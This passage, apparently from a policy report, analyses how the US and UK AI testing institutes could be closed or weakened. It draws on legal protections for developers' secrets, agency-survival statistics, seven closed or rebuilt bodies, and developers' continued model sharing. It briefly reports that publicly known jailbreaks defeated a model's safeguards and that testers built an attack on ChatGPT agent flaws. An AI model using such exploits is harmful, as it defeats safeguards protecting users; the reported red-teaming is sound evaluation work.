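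### What protects a developer's secrets

In both countries, most of the law that protects company secrets held by officials applies across government, so it covers a testing body whether or not that body has its own statute. It would still apply if a minister renamed or closed the body.

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Penalties include up to a year in prison and loss of their job. Companies cannot sue under the act, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) they can ask a court to block a planned release. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, exempts confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held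 that this exemption applies at least where the owner keeps the information private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. CAISI can give that assurance in an agreement, even without a statute of its own.

Britain relies more on judge-made law. A person who receives information in circumstances that imply secrecy owes a duty of confidence, even without a contract, and the duty can forbid using the information for a purpose other than the one it was given for. A company can enforce this duty against the Crown. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a department need not release information it received from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the supplier could sue over.

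These rules protect the information a developer supplies better than they protect testers' findings. Both exemptions cover information the government obtained from someone else, but an evaluation report is largely the government's own work. In Britain, the department would have to rely on exemptions for commercial harm or national security, neither of which applies if the public interest in disclosure is stronger. In the United States, officials could classify a report, or use the commercial exemption for any passages that reveal what the company supplied. Freedom of information exemptions also allow a government to withhold documents but don't require it to. If a minister wants to publish an unflattering finding, the developer's main protection is whatever its agreement says about publication.

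A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a research contract under a separate US statute, can fill part of this gap by letting a federal laboratory keep certain jointly produced results secret for up to five years. NIST has not announced whether the agreements with frontier developers are CRADAs.

A developer also has few ways to win compensation for a leak. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows owners to sue over stolen secrets, but it does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by the government. Order 14409 calls for "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, but under section 5 the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer would need a binding contract, or it could argue that the government had taken its property.

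The Supreme Court partly accepted the property argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide test data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data that companies submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the pesticide statute expressly promised secrecy. Companies that submitted data after Congress weakened that promise had no such claim. No statute makes a comparable promise to developers that share models with CAISI. A court might accept a promise in an agreement instead, but *Monsanto* does not settle whether one would be enough.

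A body's legal basis matters in Britain too, because Parliament often adds a secrecy offence when it sets up a body by statute. The 2005 law that created the present tax authority, for example, makes it a crime for officials to wrongly disclose information about an identifiable taxpayer. UK AISI's staff are subject to the Official Secrets Act 1989, but the Act's main offences concern subjects such as defence, intelligence and international relations, and might not cover an ordinary commercial secret. Parliament can also exempt a body from freedom of information law altogether, as it did in 2022 for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder.

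The existing protections are weakest when one government department shares a developer's information with another. A criminal law against leaks does little for the developer if the transfer is lawful. The British duty of confidence lets the developer argue that its information was shared for a purpose other than the one it was given for, but the developer would first have to find out about the transfer. A founding statute could state who may see a company's information and for what purpose, and a minister could not change those limits by announcement. A well-drafted contract could do much the same while it lasted.

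Information can also cross borders. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum that included plans to "share model access", according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* also mentions information-sharing and staff exchanges. A later agreement between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology, lists measurement, better understanding of advanced models and staff exchanges as aims for the two institutes, but not shared access. Developers usually control the interface through which testers reach a model, so they could more easily block shared access than stop officials from exchanging what they had learned.

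CAISI is also looking for technical ways to reduce the need for trust. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. They are studying how to test a model while keeping the model, the data or the test questions hidden from the other side. If this works on frontier models, testers would learn fewer secrets that a later government could misuse.

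## Statistical studies of how long government agencies last

Legal texts show who could close a testing body, but not how likely that is. Political scientists have estimated the risk of closure for other government bodies by recording when hundreds of them opened and closed. In the main American dataset, agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close in any year as agencies that presidents or departments created themselves. A change of the party in power also raised the risk in the United States, while British results on elections are mixed. None of the researchers measured whether private firms cooperated with the agencies, so their work can help a developer judge how long a body will last, but not how other firms responded to that prospect.

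### What a hazard rate measures

Most of these studies estimate a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. Researchers prefer it to an average lifespan because many agencies are still open when the data end, so their full lifespans are unknown.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, followed 398 US federal agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. Over 6,299 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), 227 of the agencies closed, so the average yearly hazard, or chance of closing, was about 3.6 per cent. At that rate, an agency has about an 86 per cent chance (0.964⁴) of surviving a four-year presidential term. If the hazard were twice as high, the chance would be about 74 per cent.

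### How often American agencies close

Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), comparing the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15 per cent, had disappeared. That is a hazard of roughly 0.3 per cent a year, less than a tenth of the post-war figure.

Much of the gap probably comes from Kaufman's sample. Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's comparison missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, which excluded many short-lived ones. The comparison also covered only the executive departments. Lewis instead listed the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 that appeared in the government's official directory. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. Lewis reports this as 62 per cent, although 251 out of 426 is 59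 per cent. Either figure is high enough for a developer to take the risk of closure seriously.

### Statutes, executive orders and departmental orders

Kaufman found no difference in survival between agencies created by statute and those created by the executive. Lewis, however, estimated that a statute roughly halved an agency's risk of being terminated at any given time, after controlling for party change, war, unemployment and other factors.

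Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used nearly the same data and found that statutory agencies were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive fifteen years than agencies created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive fifty years.

UK AISI and CAISI both rest on departmental decisions, which many of these comparisons group with presidential orders. Carpenter and Lewis separated the two.

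| How the agency was created | Hazard compared with an executive order | Approximate yearly hazard | Approximate chance of surviving four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 0.35 | 2.4% | 91% |
| Departmental order | 0.68 | 4.7% | 83% |
| Executive order | 1 | 6.8% | 75% |

The first column follows from their estimates. The other two are a rough conversion that divides the 3.6 per cent average among the agency types according to how common each was, ignoring other differences between them. The advantage of a departmental order over an executive order is only just statistically significant. If the averages applied to CAISI, a statute would raise its chance of surviving a presidential term by about eight percentage points.

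These studies' findings may not apply to AI evaluation bodies, because statutory agencies may have been stronger from the start. Congress is more likely to legislate for a body that already has allies and an accepted purpose, and those advantages would prolong its life under any legal form. Statutes also tend to come with other protections. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, examined 425 agencies and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated from presidential control. Lewis controlled for an agency's function, its size and whether the two parties shared power when it was founded, but did not measure its support from the groups it served.

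It is also unclear why a statute would help an agency last. Part of the reason may be that closing a statutory agency usually takes another law. Lewis argues that agencies shielded from the president also last because they make policies Congress likes. Lewis notes that agencies whose heads serve fixed terms, or must include members of both parties, also lasted longer, though neither rule makes closure much harder. But no measure of agency policy existed, so Lewis assumed that these agencies' policies were closer to Congress's wishes. If Lewis is right, a codified CAISI would still depend on Congress continuing to like its work.

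Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, reduced the selection problem by studying 63 bodies that all began in Franklin Roosevelt's first term and so shared a president, governing party and economic crisis. Sixteen still existed in 2007. The raw average lifespan was 36.9 years for the 25 bodies created by law and 8.5 years for the eight created by executive or departmental order. In the full statistical models, however, legal origin had no significant effect. That could mean a statute matters less than Lewis found, but eight bodies are too few to rule out a large effect.

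Boin and colleagues also found that the effect of some protections changed as a body aged. Bodies with no parent organisation faced a higher risk of termination than others for about their first five and a half years, and a lower risk after that. A young testing institute might therefore be safer inside a department than on its own.

### Changes of party and changes of minister

According to Lewis, a US agency's risk of being terminated was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. It more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control came under the full control of the other.

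The US institute faced part of this pattern in 2025. It had opened under a Democratic president and a Republican House, and it then came under a Republican president whose party also controlled Congress. Multiplying Lewis's first two effects gives a yearly risk of termination about three times as high as under a friendly president and a divided government. The institute's survival is unsurprising because even the tripled risk was fairly small.

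Agencies can also close while the party that created them is in power. Boin and colleagues report that 83 per cent of the New Deal bodies that closed did so while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress. Over half of the 63 bodies were gone within twelve years, before a Republican president or Congress could have closed them. Several existed to relieve Depression-era poverty and unemployment, and they lost their purpose as the economy recovered.

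Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British arm's-length bodies (those that work at some distance from ministers) over the period 1985 to 2008. They found that a change of governing party did not affect the bodies' risk of closure. *Agency termination in the UK*, a study of the coalition government's 2010 cull of public bodies, likewise found no significant effect of political turnover.

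*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) reached a different result for executive agencies, which deliver services within a department's responsibilities and which ministers can usually set up without legislation. It found that between 1989 and 2012, ministers sought to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, while financially independent agencies were somewhat less likely to close. The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

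The results for arm's-length bodies do not fit Moe and Caldwell's argument about parliamentary systems, which would suggest that elections endanger British agencies more than American ones. One possible reason is that abolishing an agency damages a government's reputation for keeping its commitments. Consistent with this, Greasley and Hanretty found that agencies set up to make regulation more credible were less likely to close. De Figueiredo's model, in which rivals leave each other's agencies alone, would also fit the results.

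UK AISI belongs to neither group, but it is more like an executive agency because it sits inside a department and has no statute. The results from James and colleagues therefore seem the better guide. They suggest that a cabinet reshuffle could be as dangerous for the institute as an election, and that good technical work would not be enough to protect it.

In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that non-ministerial departments, which have their own legislation and no minister at their head, lasted longer than most other types of agency, as did public bodies with executive functions. But these bodies are generally larger and cost more to abolish, so their legal form may not be why they lasted longer. British governments with heavy debts closed more agencies, whereas Carpenter and Lewis found that large deficits made closure less likely in the United States, perhaps because closing an agency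 costs money in the short term.

### When the risk is highest

Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, peaks at around five years, then falls. Earlier scholars had expected the risk to fall every year as agencies gathered supporters. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians learn about an agency mostly from its rare public failures and, because closure is hard to reverse, wait for more evidence before acting. The timing of the peak is imprecise. In one of their models, the risk in the second year is statistically indistinguishable from the risk in the fifth. UK AISI and CAISI have just turned three, so if they follow this pattern, they are in the period when closure is most likely.

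### What counts as a closure

These studies can count an agency as surviving even when it has changed a great deal. Lewis counted an agency as closed if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Boin and colleagues counted any merger or split as a closure, but not a new name combined with changes to some functions. The US institute received a new name and a narrower role in 2025 but stayed within NIST, so it would probably count as a survivor under both rules, although a developer that had shared models on the earlier terms might regard it as a different body.

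The opposite error occurs when Lewis counts the merger of four narcotics agencies into the Drug Enforcement Administration as four closures, although the merger reflected a stronger commitment to the same work. Lewis defends this count because the original design did not last. That is a reasonable test of a statute's durability but a poor measure of whether a developer's partners would still be there.

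The figures do not cover hollowing out. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead", but they left such cases out, partly because they considered them rare and partly because formal closure often follows.

The samples also probably exclude bodies like CAISI, an office within NIST. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the official directory, and Carpenter and Lewis used the same data. Small units are presumably easier to close, which would make the published hazards too low for CAISI. But Lewis's main models included only one measure of size, whether an agency had its own line in the budget, and it made no clear difference.

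### From closure risk to a developer's decision

In the earlier worked example, the developer shared if the body's yearly chance of survival was above about 0.67, or 0.81 if the developer also feared losing control of its secrets. An American agency created by departmental order has had a yearly chance of survival of about 0.95. Even if political turnover tripled the agency's yearly risk of termination to 14 per cent, its chance of survival would be 0.86, and the developer would still share. Only the most burdensome access in the example, with a threshold of 0.93, would stop being worthwhile.

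On these numbers, the ordinary risk of closure is too low to explain much reluctance to share. A developer could still hold back because it expects a government to redirect the body, replace its staff or use its findings politically. Those events may be much more common than closure, but the studies don't estimate how often they happen.

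## Earlier agencies that were closed, renamed or rebuilt

Histories of individual agencies provide some of the information missing from survival statistics, which show when an agency closed but not what happened to its staff or to the companies and experts who had been helping it. Governments stopped or redirected the work of seven American and British bodies, whose legal bases ranged from an act of Congress to a minister's announcement. Two had their own statutes, which helped one body's defenders resist, but neither body was able to keep working normally. Of the seven, only the US Cyber Safety Review Board depended on companies to volunteer sensitive information about security failures, and many did so despite its weak legal basis.

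### How companies treated the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board is the closest precedent for CAISI and UK AISI, because it had no statute of its own and no power to compel companies. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes to prevent more of them, and was meant to do the same for serious cyber incidents. The Board sat within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and began its first review in February 2022. Its members were senior officials and private-sector experts with other full-time jobs, and CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, supplied the staff.

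The Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) assessed its own performance after its first review, which concerned a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that developers had built into thousands of other programs. Over 80 companies had responded to the Board's requests, but some organisations had refused to provide some or all of what it asked for. The Board called participation "substantial, but not complete" and thought the refusals had done little harm. It also considered Log4j an "easy" case, because the flaw affected thousands of organisations and few of them faced an investigation over it. A company at the centre of a single breach might have more reason to withhold information.

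For its second review, of the extortion group Lapsus$, the Cyber Safety Review Board approached companies that had already disclosed attacks. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) reports that several cooperated actively and others declined, which limited what the Board could learn. The Board still judged that it had enough information for a meaningful review. It named targeted companies only if they agreed or a public source had already named them, so cooperating did not necessarily bring publicity.

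In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), records that Microsoft "fully cooperated", with briefings and extensive written submissions. The Board found that the intrusion had been preventable and that the company's security culture was "inadequate".

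In November 2023, during the Microsoft review, the company acknowledged to the Board that its public explanation of how the hackers got the key was inaccurate. It corrected the explanation the following March, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

Microsoft had much to lose, yet it gave a great deal of information to a body that a president could abolish in a day. This counts against the idea that legal fragility always deters sharing, but Microsoft had unusual reasons to help. The government was both a victim of the attack and a major customer. The State Department had detected the intrusion itself, so the Board had other sources, and a refusal would have looked bad in a published report. Four months before the review began, DHS had also asked Congress to give the Board subpoena power, the right to order people to testify or hand over documents. Microsoft may have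 cooperated partly because of that request.

Fragility is also a poor explanation for the refusals. The Board had the same legal basis and the same president throughout its three completed reviews, so changes in how secure it was cannot explain why companies helped more in one than in another. The Board did not publish the companies' reasons for refusing, but fear of lawsuits, regulators or embarrassment seems more likely than fear that the Board would close.

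### What the Board and the companies asked Congress for

After its first review, the Board asked Congress for a statute, limited subpoena power, legal protection for companies' information and a steady budget. When the review ended, the Board was still asking for the five full-time employees that CISA was supposed to supply, and members had been filling the gaps in their own time. The review took nearly 136 days instead of the 90 that the order allowed. The Board had also improvised its rules for handling sensitive information, and it expected clearer rules to persuade more companies to take part.

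In April 2023 the administration sent Congress DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have required the Board to request information before it could subpoena any. If the response was deficient, the Board's federal members could have approved a subpoena by a two-thirds vote, and the Attorney General could have gone to court to enforce it. Members from outside government would have had no vote, because some worked for competitors of the subpoena recipients.

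The draft also gave companies a reason to cooperate before a subpoena arrived. Information they volunteered, including in reply to a request, would have been exempt from freedom of information law. Regulators could not have used information obtained solely through a company's voluntary disclosures to take action against it. Information obtained by subpoena would not automatically have had either protection. This resembles Braithwaite's pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and a modest penalty for refusing just above it.

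Witnesses at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) disagreed about whether the Board should have subpoena power. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, feared that subpoena power would make companies' relationship with CISA more adversarial after years of voluntary sharing. Tarah Wheeler, who ran a cybersecurity company, opposed giving the power to a board that included executives but supported it for an independent body with full-time investigators. She thought the real answers often lay "about three layers deeper" than what companies told the Board. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, considered subpoenas an ordinary investigative tool, and a safe one for a body that could not punish anyone.

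Competition between companies was already a practical problem. A member of the Board told Lawfare that Google's head of security engineering had stepped aside from the Microsoft review because the two companies were rivals. A few other members did the same, leaving 12 to conduct the review. CAISI and UK AISI mostly avoid this problem by using government staff, although a tester who hopes to work for a developer later has a milder conflict of interest.

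Miller's opening statement at the hearing set out four priorities for the Board: a well-defined role, a fair way of choosing members, clear criteria for choosing incidents, and protection for companies' information. The Board's chance of surviving the next election was not among them. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a research brief published three weeks later, raised that concern. It pointed out that the Board rested on an executive order and argued for insulating it from "government turnover". One lobbyist's testimony is weak evidence, but it suggests that companies thought more about how officials would use their information than about how long the Board would last.

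### Dismissal during an inquiry

Congress did not pass the draft law. In January 2025, days into the new Trump administration, DHS ended all memberships of its advisory committees, "effective immediately". Its memo, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited the outgoing members to reapply. A former member of two other DHS committees wrote in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the mass dismissal contradicted how the department had previously run such committees. DHS also dismissed the members of its AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

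The Cyber Safety Review Board was in the early stages of its fourth review, which covered a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks known as Salt Typhoon. A dismissed member told Axios that the Board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation. Katie Moussouris, who had left the Board the previous spring, expected that any new members would have to start from scratch. They would inherit the interview notes, but in her experience only someone who had attended the interviews could turn those notes into a report.

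This is the clearest evidence in the seven cases of how a body loses expertise. When staff change, a body is much more likely to keep its files than the judgement needed to interpret them. That is the worse combination for a company, because the department keeps the company's disclosures after losing the people who understood them.

A former official who had helped to set up the Board noted in Lawfare that the administration never revoked the order that created it, even though it repealed other orders on cybersecurity. The Board therefore still formally existed but had no members. In February 2025 the nominee for deputy secretary of DHS said the department would reinstate it "at the right time". Three months later four Democratic senators asked the department to do so immediately, MeriTalk reported. Some Republicans had doubts about the old Board. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chaired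 the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, had written in March that its structure might have kept it from doing its job.

By April 2026, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a partisan source, were describing the Board as disbanded and the telephone breach as still largely unexplained. Members of Congress then began to propose replacements. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026), and a bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026). If either becomes law, the new board will have to win companies' trust nearly two years or more after the old one stopped asking for their help.

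The 2023 draft law might not have saved the Board. It would have required DHS to have one, but the Secretary would still have appointed every member. The draft did not protect members from dismissal, set a deadline for replacing them or provide funding. A Secretary could probably have removed them all on the same day, but leaving the seats empty for so long would have been harder to defend in court.

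The comparison with AI testing is also limited because the Board mostly wanted interviews and written answers about past incidents, which required little from companies beyond staff time and legal advice. In the earlier worked example, a developer shares when the burden of sharing is low, however fragile the body is. Companies' willingness to talk to the Board is therefore weak evidence that a developer would build secure access to an unreleased model for a body that might soon close.

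### Two bodies with their own statutes

The Office of Technology Assessment had much of the legal protection that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise its own committees on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it and could issue subpoenas. In practice, the office relied on panels of willing experts from companies, universities and interest groups for its studies. By the early 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and a yearly budget of around $22 million.

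Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the legislature's own spending. They gave the office no money to continue its work, and it closed at the end of September 1995. Congress did not repeal the 1972 act, which is still in the US Code.

The office's history shows why an authorisation offers less protection than it seems to. Opponents must assemble the votes to repeal a statute, but when an office depends on annual appropriations, its supporters must assemble the votes to fund it every year. CAISI's supporters would have to do the same if Congress codified the centre but left it dependent on annual funding.

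When the office closed, its staff dispersed and its outside panels ended, but its reports remain in public archives. Congress slowly rebuilt some of the capacity elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, carried out a trial technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. House appropriators also approved $6 million in 2019 to revive the original office, but the final budget did not include the money.

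Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on a yearly budget vote. The bureau can also examine financial companies and demand their records. The original law allowed the president to remove its director only for cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020.

In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the bureau's director. The acting head, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work, closed the headquarters and declined to request the next instalment of funding. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. In July Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half but did not abolish the bureau.

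The statute did slow the process. The employees' union argued in court that officials could not dismantle an agency that Congress required by law, and a federal judge blocked the mass dismissals. An appeals panel overturned the judge's order in August, but in December the full appeals court set aside the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case. Many employees were therefore still on the payroll at the end of 2025, whereas the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had lost their positions in a day.

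Although the bureau kept its employees, it dropped many of its lawsuits against companies and planned to halve the number of examinations. Courts can order an agency to stop dismissing people, but they are much less able to make it do its work well. The bureau's power to compel companies also lost much of its effect when its leaders chose not to use it. If the same happened at a testing body, a developer might have a legal duty to supply a model that nobody at the body was asking for.

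A statute still has some value despite these events. The lawsuit gave the bureau's supporters time, and later leaders could resume the work with whatever staff remained. But a developer deciding whether to share a model next month would care more about who was still testing than about whether the agency legally existed.

### An office that Congress rebuilt

President Kennedy created the White House Office of Science and Technology in 1962 with a reorganisation plan, which let a president rearrange the executive branch unless Congress objected within 60 days. President Nixon sent Congress another such plan in January 1973, and it abolished the office that July. A committee of outside scientists that advised the president also ended. Some of its members had publicly opposed projects the administration supported, including a supersonic airliner.

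Nixon had just won re-election, so this was a reorganisation under one president. The office's duties went to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, who also became science adviser. In May 1976 Congress passed a law creating a successor, the Office of Science and Technology Policy. President Ford, also a Republican, signed it, and Stever became the new office's first director.

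The White House was without a science office for less than three years, and the man who did the job in the meantime went on to lead the new office. The work continued because a separate agency with its own statute could take it on while the White House had no office for it. NIST could likewise take on the work of CAISI's testers if a future administration closed the centre but kept their jobs.

Such a gap would probably harm testing expertise more than it harmed general scientific advice. A president can find good scientists at any large university, but few people outside the developers and the two institutes have tested unreleased models with their safeguards removed. Developers also release new models several times a year, so if a team disbanded and reassembled three years later, its experience would be with models no longer in use.

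The successor's statute did not protect it from neglect either. President Trump left it without a Senate-confirmed director for nearly two years after January 2017, and its staff fell by more than half.

### British AI units under one governing party

Britain's earlier AI bodies had no statutory basis, and all of them changed without a change of governing party. Conservative-led governments announced, reorganised and closed them between 2017 and early 2024, under four prime ministers and through several rearrangements of departments.

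The AI Council was a committee of experts from business, universities and other organisations, who advised ministers while keeping their own jobs. The government announced it in 2018, appointed most of its members in 2019 and wound it up in 2023, after ministers had turned their attention to frontier models and the new Taskforce. The Office for AI was a team of civil servants that two departments set up jointly in 2018. It moved in February 2023 to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which absorbed it into its AI policy directorate within about a year.

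The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came closest to getting a firmer legal basis. The government announced the centre in November 2017 to advise on the ethical use of data and AI, and said it intended to put the centre on a statutory footing, but never did. The centre's independent advisory board ended in 2023, and in February 2024 the department renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name reflected a move away from advising on ethics and towards helping organisations adopt the technology well.

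These changes were less disruptive than the American closures. Civil servants in the Office for AI and the centre could stay in the same department, so the government probably kept some of their knowledge, but the outside advisers lost their formal role. This difference matters for UK AISI because it recruited many of its technical staff from industry and universities, and a specialist with a better-paid offer might leave over a merger that a career civil servant would accept.

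None of the three bodies tested companies' unreleased models, so they had no comparable access to lose. The centre did run into the limits of voluntary disclosure. It had no power to demand information from online platforms, and its 2020 review of how they target their users recommended giving a regulator that power.

The British cases fit James and colleagues' finding that ministers close agencies their predecessors created, even when both belong to the same party. UK AISI's history also fits, since it replaced the Taskforce under the Conservatives and stayed open under Labour. So far, changes of priority within one party have ended more British AI bodies than elections have.

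### Comparing the seven cases

| Body and founding instrument | What changed it | Age at the change, and speed | Staff and knowledge | Outside cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board: executive order | New president dismissed its members, 2025 | About 3 years; one day | Notes survived, but members' understanding left with them | Ended during an inquiry |
| Office of Technology Assessment: statute | New majority in Congress withheld its funding, 1995 | 23 years; under 11 months from the election | Staff dispersed; reports survived | Expert panels ended |
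| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: statute | New president's officials stopped most work, 2025 | About 14 years; days to stop work, but dismissals still in court at year's end | Many staff stayed, with less to do | Compulsory, but officials demanded less |
| Office of Science and Technology: reorganisation plan | Same president abolished it, 1973 | 11 years; about 5 months | Duties moved to another agency; Congress created a successor in 1976 | Committee of outside scientists ended |
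| AI Council: ministerial decision | Same governing party closed it, 2023 | About 4 years; no vote needed | Members left | Advice through the Council ended |
| Office for AI: departmental decision | Same governing party absorbed it, 2023–24 | About 6 years; about a year | Staff could stay in the department | No model access to lose |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: departmental decision | Same governing party renamed and redirected it, 2023–24 | About 6 years; some months | Staff could stay; advisory board ended | Outside board's role ended |

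All three changes that followed an election were American, and two of them affected statutory bodies. Those two are in the table because their opponents found ways around the law. Many other statutory bodies, including NIST, have outlasted changes of party without such trouble, so the two cases are not evidence that a statute makes a body more likely to be targeted after an election. The seven bodies were all chosen because they were closed or underwent a major change, so they can show how governments weaken different kinds of body, but not how often this happens.

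The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of each body's legal basis. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had powerful enemies in the industry it regulated, while the AI Council had few enemies and little power. The bodies' age, size and purpose could explain as much about how they fared as their founding instruments do.

The largest gap in this evidence is about cooperation. The Cyber Safety Review Board is the only one of the seven bodies whose work depended on companies volunteering sensitive information. It stopped work when it lost its members, so there was no later period in which companies could have shared less with it. The US AI Safety Institute is a better test because in 2025 it lost its founding order but kept its staff and continued asking the same companies for access.

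## Developer access to the US institute through changes of order, name and policy

Developers kept sharing models with the US institute after its founding order was revoked in January 2025 and it was renamed that June. The number of developers with public agreements then rose from two to five. In 2026 the institute lost influence. White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments, and other parts of the government decided to restrict models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

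Between January 2025 and June 2026, six events changed the institute's legal position, its partners or its public standing.

| Event | Publicly known sharing before | Publicly known sharing after |
|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Order 14110, January 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements, and the institute has tested a new model from each | Both continue, and Anthropic shares Claude Opus 4 before its launch |
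| Lutnick renames the institute, June 2025 | The same two developers | The same two, both of which describe close work with testers |
| New agreements, 5 May 2026 | Two public agreements and more than 40 completed evaluations | Five public agreements |
| Commerce Department removes its page on those agreements, May 2026 | Five public agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI share new models; nothing public on the three companies named on the page |
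| Trump signs Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | Testing mainly through CAISI | CAISI still tests, and the NSA and others set up a second route |
| Reported halt to CAISI's publications, June 2026 | Some results public | Testing continues, with few results public |

### Testing before and after the first two changes

The institute carried out its first published tests of unreleased models jointly with its British counterpart. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. Both evaluations covered biology, hacking and software development. OpenAI's model solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The American team also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, on the Anthropic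 model, and most of them worked. The institutes were able to publish both sets of results, including this unfavourable finding, within about four weeks of each model's release.

Trump revoked the Biden order a month after the o1 results came out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic took the opportunity to withdraw. Anthropic reported that both institutes had tested Claude Opus 4 before its launch in May 2025, four months after the revocation and less than two weeks before Lutnick renamed the US institute.

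In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the institutes. CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and had built an attack that used them and worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic described giving testers versions of its models that ranged from fully protected to unprotected, along with internal documents on how its safeguards worked.

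These accounts are the best public evidence on the depth of access and follow-through in this period, and they contain no sign that either company reduced its cooperation after the renaming. But the companies chose what to disclose. Anthropic's account also covers a long period without dating each kind of access, so some of the deeper access probably began before June 2025.

NIST reported more than 40 evaluations in May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. It did not date them or divide them by company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pace fell after the revocation. Outsiders also know the names of only some of the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the technical report on a model that was publicly available by June 2026, includes a section on CAISI's evaluation of the model's hacking ability.

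### Three new partners and a missing web page

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came a day after reports that the administration was considering "pre-clearance", or government approval of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). The Trump administration had therefore written or revised the terms for all five developers.

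Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the three newcomers, are a better test of whether fragility deters developers than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had presumably built most of what testing required before January 2025. In the earlier worked example, the set-up cost can deter a developer only until it has paid, so a company that has already paid has little reason to stop. The newcomers signed after seeing a president revoke the institute's order and a cabinet secretary change its role. But signing takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that fragility does not deter them. NIST also called the collaborations "expanded", which suggests that at least one of the three had worked with the institute before.

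Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained to Reuters why the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was still asking Lutnick why.

The removal showed the companies that the department might, without explanation, stop acknowledging a partnership, which could matter to a developer that wanted public credit for cooperating. Testing of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI continued that month and the next. Neither company was named on the missing page, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about the three that were.

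### The halt to publications

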